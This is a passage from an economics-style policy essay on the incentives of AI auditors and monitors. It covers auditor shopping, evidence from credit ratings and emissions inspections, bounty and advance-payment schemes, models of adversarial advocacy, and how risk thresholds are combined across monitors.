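Auditor shopping means choosing or switching to the auditor expected to give the most favourable verdict. It can make audits misleading even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors score the risk of Larkfield's model, Larkfield 3, with higher scores meaning more danger, and the true score is 50. Auditing is imprecise, so an honest auditor's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60. If Larkfield commissions several audits and publishes only the lowest score, that score will probably understate the risk.

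With *n* independent auditors, the expected lowest score is 40 + 20/(*n* + 1). The *n* random scores divide the range from 40 to 60 into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, and the lowest score is one gap above 40. Suppose also that the law allows a release only if the published score is 45 or lower. Larkfield 3 should fail, but its chance of passing rises quickly with the number of auditors.

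| Auditors Larkfield consults | Expected lowest score | Chance that the lowest score is 45 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25% |
| 2 | 46.7 | 44% |
| 4 | 44 | 68% |
| 9 | 42 | 92% |

If Larkfield had to publish all four scores and the regulator used their average, the expected result would again be 50. The model's chance of passing would be about 4%, much lower than with a single auditor, because independent errors tend to cancel out. The same four audits can therefore make the decision much better or much worse, depending on who selects the reports.

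A reader who knew that Larkfield had consulted four auditors could correct for this by adding six points to the published score. But Larkfield has no reason to say how many it consulted. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a more realistic model of shopping for credit ratings and concluded that investors can be worse off with two agencies than with one, even though two ratings could tell them more. Agencies are most tempted to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors take ratings at face value and failures that would damage a reputation are less likely, and AI may be in such a period now.

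Bolton and colleagues propose that companies pay for a rating before they see it, and that agencies disclose every rating they produce. Under the first rule, an agency gets its fee whether or not the client likes the result, and the second keeps the client from hiding a bad one. Similarly, an AI developer could register each audit with the government before it began, and the register would show any audit that never produced a report. The register would matter even with only one auditor. METR let companies withdraw silently from its Frontier Risk Report. If Larkfield had one auditor and withdrew whenever her score was above 50, the published scores would average 45, the same as if it had picked the best of three.

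Requiring developers to publish their audits doesn't stop them from choosing an auditor they know is lenient. If one of four auditors always scores a model's risk ten points too low, a developer can hire only her and publish everything she writes. To prevent this, someone else would have to check her work or choose the auditor.

### What happened when Fitch challenged Moody's and S&P

For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated credit ratings. Fitch was much smaller until it began to expand through mergers in 1997. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew more in some industries than in others, so *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) could compare industries where competition had increased a lot with those where it had increased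 little. In real estate, for example, Fitch's average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12% to 15%.

Becker and Milbourn found that when Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), the average rating from Moody's and S&P rose by about a fifth of a step, as if one company in five had moved up a step, such as from A- to A. The estimate fell to about one company in nine when they compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its finances. For individual bonds, it was roughly one in 17.

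The ratings also became less informative. In one test, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated more highly, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. This is a large loss for investors, who use ratings mainly to tell safe borrowers from risky ones.

Shopping probably doesn't explain these results. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so a company could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't get rid of the other two. Becker and Milbourn think the likelier cause was a weaker incentive to protect a reputation, since an agency has less to lose from careless ratings when a competitor will take some of its future profits. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, found the same effect in a theoretical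 model where agencies weigh their reputation against their fees. Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, had suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition may penalise quality, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). He had an interest in saying so, because Moody's was one of the two dominant agencies, but the research gives his claim some support.

Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect or whether it exists. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found that its link with higher ratings depended on how one controls for differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* used data for 2000 to 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency,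 DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of ratings of insurance companies, which became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. They also point out that their own data cover ordinary corporate bonds, not the bundles of loans that failed in 2008.

Competition seems to make stock analysts more accurate. Large investors pay for the analysts' forecasts indirectly, and everyone can see within months whether a forecast was right. Rating agencies are usually paid by the companies whose bonds they rate, and those bonds may not come due for ten or 20 years after the first rating. An AI auditor paid by the developer she audits is more like a rating agency, and her mistakes may be even harder to see, because companies default far more often than AI models cause catastrophes.

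### Car inspections in New York

New York State's vehicle emissions tests are a closer match for a regulatory market. The state sets the standard, licenses private garages to test cars, audits the garages and revokes licences. Drivers must have their cars tested but can choose where. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010.

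A garage loses business by being strict. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Bennett and colleagues compared garages with different numbers of rivals within a fifth of a mile and found that each additional rival raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this meant passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

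Several comparisons suggest that the effect comes from competition rather than from cleaner cars at garages with many competitors nearby. The effect remained after Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. It did not appear at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. It was much weaker for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Most of the effect came from cars made before 2001, whose test is easier to manipulate.

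New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. This is evidence against the idea that new entrants would raise standards in AI auditing. A new red team would have no reputation to protect and would urgently need its first clients. However, new garages with no rivals nearby passed fewer cars than established garages did, so being new did not in itself make garages lenient.

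The state did supervise this market. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 more. Fewer than one garage in 50 lost its licence even temporarily, which evidently wasn't enough to deter the rest. A stricter standard doesn't necessarily help either. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed at once. Many inspectors seem to have adjusted their results instead of failing more cars.

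The New York evidence doesn't show that competition causes most of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed older tests, so one more rival makes a bad situation only slightly worse. Hadfield and Clark could also reply that their regulators would be free to compete on price and so have less need to offer leniency. That might help with small companies. But a month's delay to a launch could cost Larkfield far more than it would save by choosing the cheapest auditor, so it would still value a lenient one. It would be easier to copy the fleet garages and ensure that an auditor has no repair or consulting business to lose.

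### Competing to find faults

In all these markets, a firm gains customers by pleasing the company or driver it is supposed to check. Auditors could also compete to find faults. A contestant in a public red-teaming competition gains nothing by going easy on a model, and the faults that others miss are the most valuable ones to find. In Wang and Xu's (2015) model of rating agencies, the effect of competition also depends on the agencies' incentives. More competition makes ratings less accurate when the issuer pays for them, but reduces rating inflation when agencies can also publish unsolicited ratings. If a third party pays the agencies, all of them report truthfully.

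*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) explains why a government policy of paying auditors for each unsafe developer they catch could fail. In its model, 50 auditors each decide whether to invest in good tools. A careful auditor invests and catches unsafe behavior 60% of the time, while a careless one saves the money and catches nothing. Each of 50 AI companies can see how good its auditor is before deciding whether to take precautions. Skipping precautions lets a company develop AI faster, but it has to slow down if its auditor catches it. The government can't tell the careful auditors from the careless ones.

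Suppose that good tools cost an auditor 1 unit and the government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company she catches. Companies soon learn to be safe whenever they face a careful auditor. The government wanted this, but the careful auditor now catches nobody and earns no bounty, so she ends up 1 unit worse off than a careless auditor who didn't buy the tools. Over time auditors stop buying the tools, and companies go back to skipping precautions. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the careful auditor still never collects it.

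Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back from any that miss unsafe behavior they should have caught. They call these payments "vigilant incentives". The table shows what each kind of auditor earns under the two schemes when companies behave safely only if their auditor is careful.

| Payment scheme | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | -1 | 0 |
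| 1.2 in advance, returned after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

The advance payment has to be larger than the cost of the tools, or careful auditors will still lose money. Even then, some auditors in the model become careless again after companies have been safe for a while, and some companies take advantage. The scheme also works less well with about ten AI companies than with 50, which is discouraging for frontier AI.

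A more serious difficulty is that the government has to find out what auditors miss. Bova et al. say it would need to monitor AI companies independently. An incident, a whistleblower or a second audit could show, before any catastrophe, that a developer had skipped precautions. But if none did, careless auditors would keep their money and the scheme would subsidize them.

Bova et al. also compared private auditors with a government regulator that was equally good at detecting unsafe behavior. The government deterred more unsafe behavior because it never became careless. Bova et al. still preferred the auditors when risks were uncertain, since a government that always inspects would also slow down companies whose products were fairly harmless. They add that this drawback matters much less when AI could do great harm to outsiders, so their results give some support to direct government inspection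 of the most dangerous models.

Bounties still have a use. Many technology companies pay outsiders to report security faults, and Bova et al. think these programmes work because the company wants to know about the faults and suffers little when someone finds one. Red teams are also unlikely to run out of faults to find soon, given how many attacks succeeded in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. The trap in the model concerns a developer's conduct, such as whether it skips safety tests when no competent auditor is checking. It might therefore be sensible for a government to pay red teams for each fault they find in an AI model and pay auditors of conduct in advance.

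Scholl also objects to random assignment, the usual remedy for shopping. He argues that if developers can't choose their auditors, auditors lose the competitive incentive to improve, which was the reason for having a market. But an assigning body could keep that incentive by giving more work, or higher fees, to the teams that miss the fewest faults. The teams would then compete to satisfy the body that checks them rather than Larkfield. With so few frontier developers, a team might get only one or two assignments a year, too few to show how good it is, so the assigning body would have to set extra tests between audits, such as models with known faults.

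## Can monitors with opposed aims still bring out the facts?

Most remedies for biased auditing are meant to make the auditor neutral. Criminal courts instead have a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each argue for one side, and the judge or jury is supposed to learn the facts from the contest. Something similar might work for AI, where the people who examine developers range from campaigners who want releases stopped to researchers who think the worst fears are exaggerated. They are unlikely to agree on values soon, but they don't have to if rivals who want different decisions can bring out the facts between them.

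Economists have studied this question since the 1980s. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what the rivals can hide and how shrewd the judge is. The judge is whoever makes the decision, such as a regulator, a court or a company's board.

### One monitor on each side

Suppose Larkfield 3 has a fault, which is evidence against releasing it, and a safeguard that works better than anyone expected, which is evidence for releasing it. Each monitor who looks has a 0.6 probability of finding any given piece of evidence, independently of the other monitors. Partisan monitors publish only the evidence that supports the decision they want, but they can't forge evidence.

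Two monitors who both want the release stopped will miss the fault only if neither finds it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they publish the fault with probability 0.84. They never publish the reassuring evidence, although at least one finds it just as often. If one monitor opposes the release and the other supports it, each kind of evidence is published with probability 0.6.

| Monitors | Chance that the fault comes out | Chance that the reassuring evidence comes out |
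|---|---|---|
| Two who want the release stopped | 84% | 0% |
| Two who want the release to go ahead | 0% | 84% |
| One on each side | 60% | 60% |
| Two on each side | 84% | 84% |
| One honest neutral | 60% | 60% |
| Two honest neutrals | 84% | 84% |

Replacing one of the two critics with a supporter lowers the regulator's chance of learning about the fault by 24 percentage points, because the supporter keeps quiet when only he finds it. A regulator who cared only about faults would therefore prefer two critics. But she would sometimes block a model that was safe enough, because nobody had told her about the safeguard.

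One honest neutral monitor does as well as the opposed pair at half the cost, so partisanship has no value in itself. The advantage of the opposed pair is that the regulator already assumes both monitors are biased, so it doesn't need to know who is honest. If there were a 30% chance that the neutral monitor secretly favoured Larkfield and would hide the fault, the chance of learning about the fault would fall from 60% to 42%.

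The 84% figures depend on the monitors searching independently. If they share blind spots, adding a second monitor on the same side helps less.

### How a sceptical judge reads silence

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition is sometimes unnecessary for this and sometimes not enough, in a model where the parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

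A rival monitor may be unnecessary if the regulator is sophisticated and well informed. Suppose she knows that Larkfield has run a safety test, scored from 0 to 10, and that it can prove its score. If Larkfield says nothing, she assumes that it scored 0, so a company that scored even 1 would rather publish. If she assumed an average score instead, the result would be the same but take longer. Companies with above-average scores would publish, which would lower the average among the silent ones, and this would repeat until only the worst had any reason to stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can reveal every company's score.

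However, the regulator has to know that the evidence exists. If Larkfield might never have run the test, it may be silent because it has no result to report. Companies could withdraw from METR's Frontier Risk Report without any announcement, so readers could not hold a company's silence against it. A public register of audits would partly substitute for a rival monitor by showing when a company had stayed silent about an audit.

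An unsophisticated judge believes what she hears and doesn't ask what is missing. Larkfield can show her only the good results, and a second party that wanted the same decision would do the same. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition helps such a judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whenever she is about to make a mistake, someone with the evidence to correct her would gain by showing it. She then needs much less prior knowledge or shrewdness, and sometimes none. In other settings she needs both competing parties and scepticism.

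This result is more optimistic than the Larkfield example because the parties already hold the evidence. Real monitors have to find it and may fail, so a regulator shouldn't assume there is no fault just because a critic reports nothing. If she thought a fault was 50% likely before the critic looked, she should still consider it 29% likely after the critic finds nothing. If two independent critics found nothing, the figure would be 14%.

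### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may put more effort into finding evidence than one neutral investigator. In their model, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate it in *Sequential Advocacy*, a judge chooses between two opposite changes and the status quo. She makes a change if she has evidence for it and none for the opposite change. If she has evidence for both or for neither, she keeps the status quo. Evidence is hard to specify in a contract, so she has to base an investigator's pay on the decision instead.

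Suppose a regulator can tighten, relax or keep the safeguards required of Larkfield. Looking for evidence for either change costs an investigator *K* and succeeds with probability 0.6. A single neutral investigator gets a bonus if the rules change. If she looks only for reasons to tighten them, she has a 60% chance of the bonus. If she also looks for reasons to relax them, evidence on the two sides cancels out, so she gets the bonus only if exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. Searching both sides would double her work and lower her chance of the bonus, so she searches only one.

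The regulator could instead hire two advocates, one for each side, and pay each only if her side wins. Each advocate wins if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. A prize of *K*/0.24, or about 4.2*K*, is just enough to make her search. On average the regulator pays 2*K* in total, which is what the two searches cost.

When evidence is harder to find, a neutral investigator may be willing to look for it on both sides, but at a high price. If each search succeeds with probability 0.4, the bonus has to be at least 12.5*K*, and the regulator pays 6*K* on average for work that costs 2*K*. Two advocates would still do the same work for 2*K*.

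The argument therefore depends on whether monitors are rewarded according to what the regulator decides. If the regulator could pay for each piece of evidence, a neutral investigator would look for evidence on both sides, and advocates would have no advantage. Evaluators at non-profits have salaries, and many presumably want to get the answer right. But a weaker version of the problem seems plausible, because a report that describes both a serious fault and an effective safeguard against it may change nothing, and will probably get less attention from journalists and donors than a report on the fault alone.

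This simple version leaves out a drawback of advocates, which is that a critic looking for faults may find reassuring evidence and has no reason to publish it. The judge could then keep a bad rule because one side had found nothing and the other had hidden what it found.

Beniers and colleagues add that it may be better for the advocates to take turns. If both search for several months and the critic finds a fault early, Larkfield's defender can at best restore the status quo. He will then give up unless the regulator also pays him for that outcome, in which case he may be paid for doing nothing.

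Suppose there is a 75% chance that evidence exists on each side, and that a round of searching finds existing evidence 80% of the time. The first round succeeds with probability 0.6. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability only 0.3, because the failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. When both advocates search at once for two rounds, the formulas imply that each must earn about 1.9*K* more than her costs on average. If the critic finishes her two rounds before the defender starts his, the excess falls to 1.0*K* each, but the process takes twice as long. This delay would matter a great deal before a launch but much less in a routine yearly review.

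Taking turns can also save work when the only choice is whether to release the model. If the regulator would release it by default, the critic should go first, because if she finds no problems, nobody needs to look for reassuring evidence.

### Choosing which tests to run

A company that chooses its own test can mislead a regulator without lying or hiding any results. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a company's model, Larkfield 3, is safe enough, and will allow its release only if she becomes at least 80% sure. The company designs a test just accurate enough to meet that threshold. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes one time in six. The chance of a pass is 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5, and 0.4/0.5 = 80% of models that pass are safe. The regulator knows all this and still has good reason to allow the release after a pass. The company therefore gets its release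 half the time, though the model is safe only 40% of the time.

Now suppose a critic can run tests too. After a pass, the regulator is only just sure enough to allow the release, so the critic gains by running any further test that might expose an unsafe model, since it could change her mind. If the critic's tests leave the regulator unsure and unwilling to allow the release, Larkfield gains by offering a more informative test. One side always wants more testing until the regulator knows whether the model is safe.

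Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study this kind of contest. The parties begin with no private information. They publicly choose what to investigate, see the results privately and can then disclose them in a form others can verify. If every party can choose any investigation, more competition tends to reveal more information.

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica show that this need not be true when the choice of tests is limited. Competition is then guaranteed to reveal no less than collusion only if each party can bring about any more informative outcome by itself, whatever the others do. A critic who can use only the public version of a model doesn't meet this condition. Larkfield might have a test that would settle the matter, and the critic could neither run it nor make Larkfield run it.

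In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested whether competing senders reveal more information than a single sender. A single sender tended to choose a noisy test, as the theory predicts, and the receiver followed the sender's suggestion. Two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total. This is encouraging evidence that competition increases disclosure, but the senders did not have to negotiate for access to what they were testing.

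### When nobody can check the claims

Sometimes a monitor can't show the evidence for her claim. For example, she may have read thousands of internal transcripts that she can't publish and concluded that the risk is 7 out of 10. Economists call such claims "cheap talk" if there is no penalty for making a false one.

Two opposed experts don't help much if they are arguing about a single number. Suppose both know the true risk, but one wants the regulator to be stricter than she would like to be and the other wants her to be more lenient. One says the risk is 8 and the other says 3. She knows at least one of them is lying, but not which. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) shows that honest reporting on a single scale is possible in some versions of this game, but only if the regulator reacts to disagreement in contrived ways. Honest reporting breaks down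 if there is even a tiny chance that an expert has made a mistake.

The judge can do much better when she has two questions to decide. Suppose the regulator has to choose how long to delay Larkfield 3 and how strict its safeguards should be. A campaign group wants a longer delay than she does but agrees with her about how to weigh the safeguards. A business association wants looser safeguards but agrees with her about the delay. She should ask the campaign group only about the safeguards and the business association only about the delay. Neither has a reason to lie, because each wants the same answer as she does to the question she asks it. This works however large the conflict of interest is, as Battaglini (2002) emphasises.

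Most groups disagree with a regulator about more than one thing. If a group wants both a longer delay and stricter safeguards than she does, there is still some trade-off between the two on which its interests match hers, and she can question it about that. By questioning two groups this way, she can learn the whole truth, unless both want to shift delay and safeguards in the same proportion, even if in opposite directions. For example, the method fails if one group wants a longer delay and stricter safeguards and the other wants an equally proportioned move toward a shorter delay and looser safeguards. Exactly opposed groups are therefore a poor choice when she can't check the evidence, though they are ideal when she can.

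This method would be hard to use on real AI companies because the regulator has to know what each expert wants, and both experts have to know all the facts. Real lobbyists also prefer to choose their own subjects. Battaglini cites the 1977 US House debate on the Clean Air Act, in which supporters of tighter rules talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and opponents talked about jobs.

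In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari (2022) considers experts who can lie to a judge, but bigger lies have greater drawbacks for the liar. For an AI monitor, these might be the work of preparing a misleading analysis or the damage to her reputation. The judge has two options, and the experts know which is better for the judge.

Consulting experts with opposed interests in public, one after the other, is the only simple procedure that gets honest reports without wasted effort and still works if the experts can discuss their plans beforehand. Consulting two experts privately can work if neither knows what the other will say, but the experts can defeat this procedure by talking first. Two experts who want the same thing can coordinate even in public. If experts lose nothing by lying, none of the procedures is efficient, and if they would lose too much for lying ever to be worthwhile,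 all of them are.

A simplified example shows why taking turns works. Suppose the regulator should allow Larkfield 3 only if its true safety margin is zero or more. Permission is worth 4 units to Larkfield, which loses 1 unit for each point it exaggerates. The critic speaks first, and if she reports a negative margin, the regulator will allow the release only if Larkfield then reports a margin of at least 4. If the true margin is -1, Larkfield would lose 5 units by reporting 4, more than the permission is worth, so it gives up. If the true margin is 1, it would lose only 3 units, so it would make the report and win. The critic therefore has nothing to gain from lying. Since she tells the truth, Larkfield never has to exaggerate. Vaccari compares the second speaker's task to proving a case "beyond a reasonable doubt".

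### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

These models suggest that monitors can establish the facts without sharing values if five conditions hold: the monitors have equal access, they can produce evidence that others can check, they don't collude, a capable judge weighs the evidence, and every affected interest is represented. Some of the models work without one or two of these conditions. In the oversight of AI developers today, equal access and representation are clearly missing, and the other three conditions are only partly met.

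**Equal access.** The developer is one of the parties, usually the one that wants the release, and it has access to all the evidence. Suppose Larkfield's staff find 95% of the evidence, an outside critic finds 20%, and each reports only what helps its case. Reassuring evidence then comes out 95% of the time and a fault only 20% of the time. A regulator who took both sides at their word would usually miss the fault, and might be too confident because a critic had looked.

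METR's team at Anthropic has much better access than this, but it is there to assess the risk, not to argue against releases. The campaign groups that argue against releases work mostly from public documents. Developers chose the evaluators they let in, and a company is unlikely to choose its fiercest opponent. Adding more evaluators on the same terms wouldn't create a pair with opposed aims.

Faults are often easy for others to verify. When the US government team found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, it could show OpenAI how to reproduce them. Evidence of safety is harder to verify, because no single demonstration proves that a model will never do something. Critics would therefore have an easier job than defenders even with equal access, and a judge who only counted the pieces of evidence on each side would be too strict.

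Redactions, however, would keep a rival evaluator from properly challenging METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, because most of the key evidence is secret. The estimate is therefore closer to Vaccari's case, in which readers rely partly on the penalty the speaker would face for a false report. METR would lose a great deal if someone exposed it as dishonest, but this does not protect readers against an honest mistake.

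**A judge who can weigh the evidence.** In all these models, the judge wants to make the right decision and has no private stake in which way the evidence points. For most releases, though, the judge is the developer, and a company with a launch date has such a stake. The OpenAI Foundation committee that will receive Transluce's full findings is somewhat removed from the people running the launch but belongs to the same organisation. Governments can act as judges, as the US Commerce Department did when it suspended Fable 5, but few have enough specialists.

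California's lawsuit against OpenAI is probably the closest thing to the procedure in the theory. The two sides want opposite outcomes, they argue largely in public and in turn, and American courts can make a company hand over documents. The judge has no stake in the outcome. She probably won't be an expert on AI, but Milgrom and Roberts's result suggests that her lack of expertise matters less when the parties are truly opposed and both have the evidence. The main disadvantage is that the state sued after the incidents, and a court case can take years. A regulator would need something like a short hearing before a release.

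There is no public evidence that AI monitors have agreed to hide findings, but they could produce much the same result without an agreement. Every evaluator that wants access has to stay on good terms with developers, as METR did when it decided which redactions to contest. If two evaluators each soften a report for this reason, readers may think the two mild reports confirm each other.

The developers also negotiate with each evaluator privately. In Vaccari's model, collusion can undermine private consultation but not public argument between opponents. Embedding several groups that disagree openly, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks, would be closer to public argument, provided that at least one group was willing to lose its access.

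Monitors with opposed aims bring out a fact only if one of them gains by revealing it. The evaluators with the best access mostly study deception, sabotage, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Suppose Larkfield 3 gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili. Larkfield would rather not publicise this, and a group that worries about human extinction may never look for it. Arguments between the two about sabotage would not reveal the problem.

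People who would benefit from an early release are also poorly represented. Patients waiting for a new drug might want a research model sooner, but only the developer has much reason to say so. Its interests overlap only partly with theirs, so a sceptical judge will discount what it says. An AI regulator could fund advocates for groups that have no monitor of their own, though someone would have to decide which groups qualify. Many American states already fund an office to represent household customers when a utility company asks to raise its prices, since no single customer would find it worthwhile to hire a lawyer.

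Meeting all five conditions would settle only the facts, and not whether the danger was acceptable.

### Do opponents converge when they work together?

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree work together on a study or a set of questions to try to resolve their dispute. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one in which 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts disagreed about the risk that AI poses to humanity over the next century. They spent a long time considering each other's arguments and new information, but their views changed little. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), describes the project as exploring the method's limits.

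This result is discouraging, but it doesn't directly test opposed monitors. No experiment today can settle what AI will do by the end of the century. A monitor usually has to answer a narrower question, such as whether a safeguard stops a particular attack, which evidence can settle much more easily.

Past accuracy doesn't settle the larger dispute either. The institute held an earlier tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so a judge would have learned little about which side to trust by comparing their records.

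Another attempt went better, perhaps because it concerned the near future. In July 2025, at a workshop held by the research centre CSET, people with very different expectations of AI spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. They found none, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay that grew out of the discussion. Some of its authors think AI could transform the world within a decade, while others expect slower change, like the change that followed electricity.

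Both camps want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems regularly during training and again at the end. They also support safe harbours for researchers, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Both think rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and want companies to disclose safety incidents and relevant evaluation results quickly. They could therefore ask an auditor for much the same information, despite disagreeing about why it matters. This is only modest evidence about how rivals behave, since the authors chose to write together and had no release decision to dispute.

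The two camps also disagree about what the information would mean. Both expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The gradualists think these scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do a software engineer's job. The other camp thinks some of the benchmarks are important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. Even if both camps accepted an auditor's score, they would draw different conclusions from it.

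Scientists in other fields report mixed results too. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said the collaboration had changed beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of this last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. An answer like that would help a regulator. If Larkfield is right that its safeguard stops ordinary users, and its critic is right that it fails against experts, the regulator can decide who should get access.

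Opponents are more likely to get this far if they agree on the test before they see the result. Larkfield and its critic could write down in advance which attacks to try, how many times to try them, and what success rate would change each side's mind. Neither could then dismiss an unwelcome result by complaining about the method. The joint essay describes a similar effort on a larger scale to develop measurements that would show early on which camp's predictions are coming true.

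## Who decides how much risk is acceptable when monitors disagree?

Suppose Larkfield and its critic agree on a test in advance, run it, and both accept the result. They now share an estimate of how dangerous Larkfield 3 is, but to decide whether to release it, they also need a risk threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a model should not be trained, used or released. No test can determine that threshold, because it depends on how much danger people will tolerate in return for a model's benefits.

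### One estimate, two verdicts

People can agree on the facts about a model and still disagree about whether to release it. Suppose everyone agrees that Larkfield 3 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion loss and would bring $5 billion of benefits. The expected loss, which is the probability times the size, is $100 million. Someone who wants benefits to exceed expected losses would release the model, since the benefits are 50 times as large. But the chance of disaster is ten times too high for someone who wants it to stay below 1 in 10,000, so they would block the release.

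The two rules can also disagree the other way round. A model with a 1 in 20,000 chance of the same loss would meet the 1 in 10,000 threshold. But its expected loss is $5 million, so it would fail the other test if it brought only $3 million of benefits.

Both rules have awkward consequences. If benefits only have to exceed expected losses, Larkfield could release its model even if the chance of disaster were almost 1 in 20. Under a fixed threshold, benefits don't count, so a model that could cure malaria has to meet the same limit as one that writes advertisements.

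Part of the disagreement is about who gains and who loses. Most of the $5 billion might go to Larkfield and its customers, while the loss could fall on people who had never used the model. The kind of loss also matters. If a regulator values a life at $10 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people has the same expected cost as the financial gamble, $100 million, but many people who would accept the financial gamble would refuse this one.

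A threshold also needs a unit, such as risk per release or risk per decade. A chance of 1 in 1,000 may sound small for one release, but if the industry made 20 such releases a year, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years would be 18%. At 1 in 10,000 per release, it would be 2%. Two people who seem to disagree about a threshold may have different units in mind.

### Whose threshold wins?

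Now suppose three monitors agree that Larkfield 3 has a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. One would accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, another 1 in 2,000, and the most lenient 1 in 200. The strictest would block the release and the other two would allow it. Whether the release goes ahead depends on how the law combines their opinions. The table also shows the outcome if the risk were 1 in 1,000.

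| Rule | Threshold that decides | Risk of 1 in 3,000 | Risk of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor can veto | 1 in 10,000 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Majority vote | 1 in 2,000 | Released | Blocked |
| Developer picks one monitor | 1 in 200 | Released | Released |

If every monitor has a veto, the strictest monitor's values determine how much risk is acceptable, whereas the most lenient monitor's do if the developer can choose which monitor to follow. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 50, even though all three monitors are honest and agree on the facts. Adding monitors can widen the gap, because a new one might be stricter or more lenient than all the existing ones.

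Under majority vote, the monitor with the middle threshold decides, so a single extremist has little influence. If the most lenient monitor announced that it would accept a risk of 1 in 10, the deciding threshold would still be 1 in 2,000. Averaging the three thresholds would be much easier to manipulate, because the same announcement would move the average from about 1 in 540 to about 1 in 30. But adding monitors can change the result of a majority vote. Two more monitors who accept 1 in 200 would move the middle threshold to 1 in 200, so whoever decides which monitors get a vote has much of the power.

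Voting becomes more confusing when monitors disagree about the facts as well. Suppose they reach these conclusions:

| Monitor | Threshold | Estimated risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Block |
| Middle | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Block |
| Lenient | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5,000 | Release |

Suppose three monitors vote on whether to release a model. Strict and a third monitor both estimate the risk at 1 in 5,000, which Strict considers too high and the third monitor would accept. Middle would also accept a risk of that size, but thinks the actual risk is higher. A vote on the verdict blocks the model by two to one, but separate votes on the estimate and the threshold would release it, because a majority thinks the risk is 1 in 5,000 and a majority would accept that. A regulator who saw only the verdicts would also miss that Strict and Middle object for different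 reasons. A better test might persuade Middle that the risk is lower than it thought, but Strict already agrees with the lower estimate and still objects. Monitors should therefore publish their estimates and thresholds separately.

### The FRONTIER Act's test

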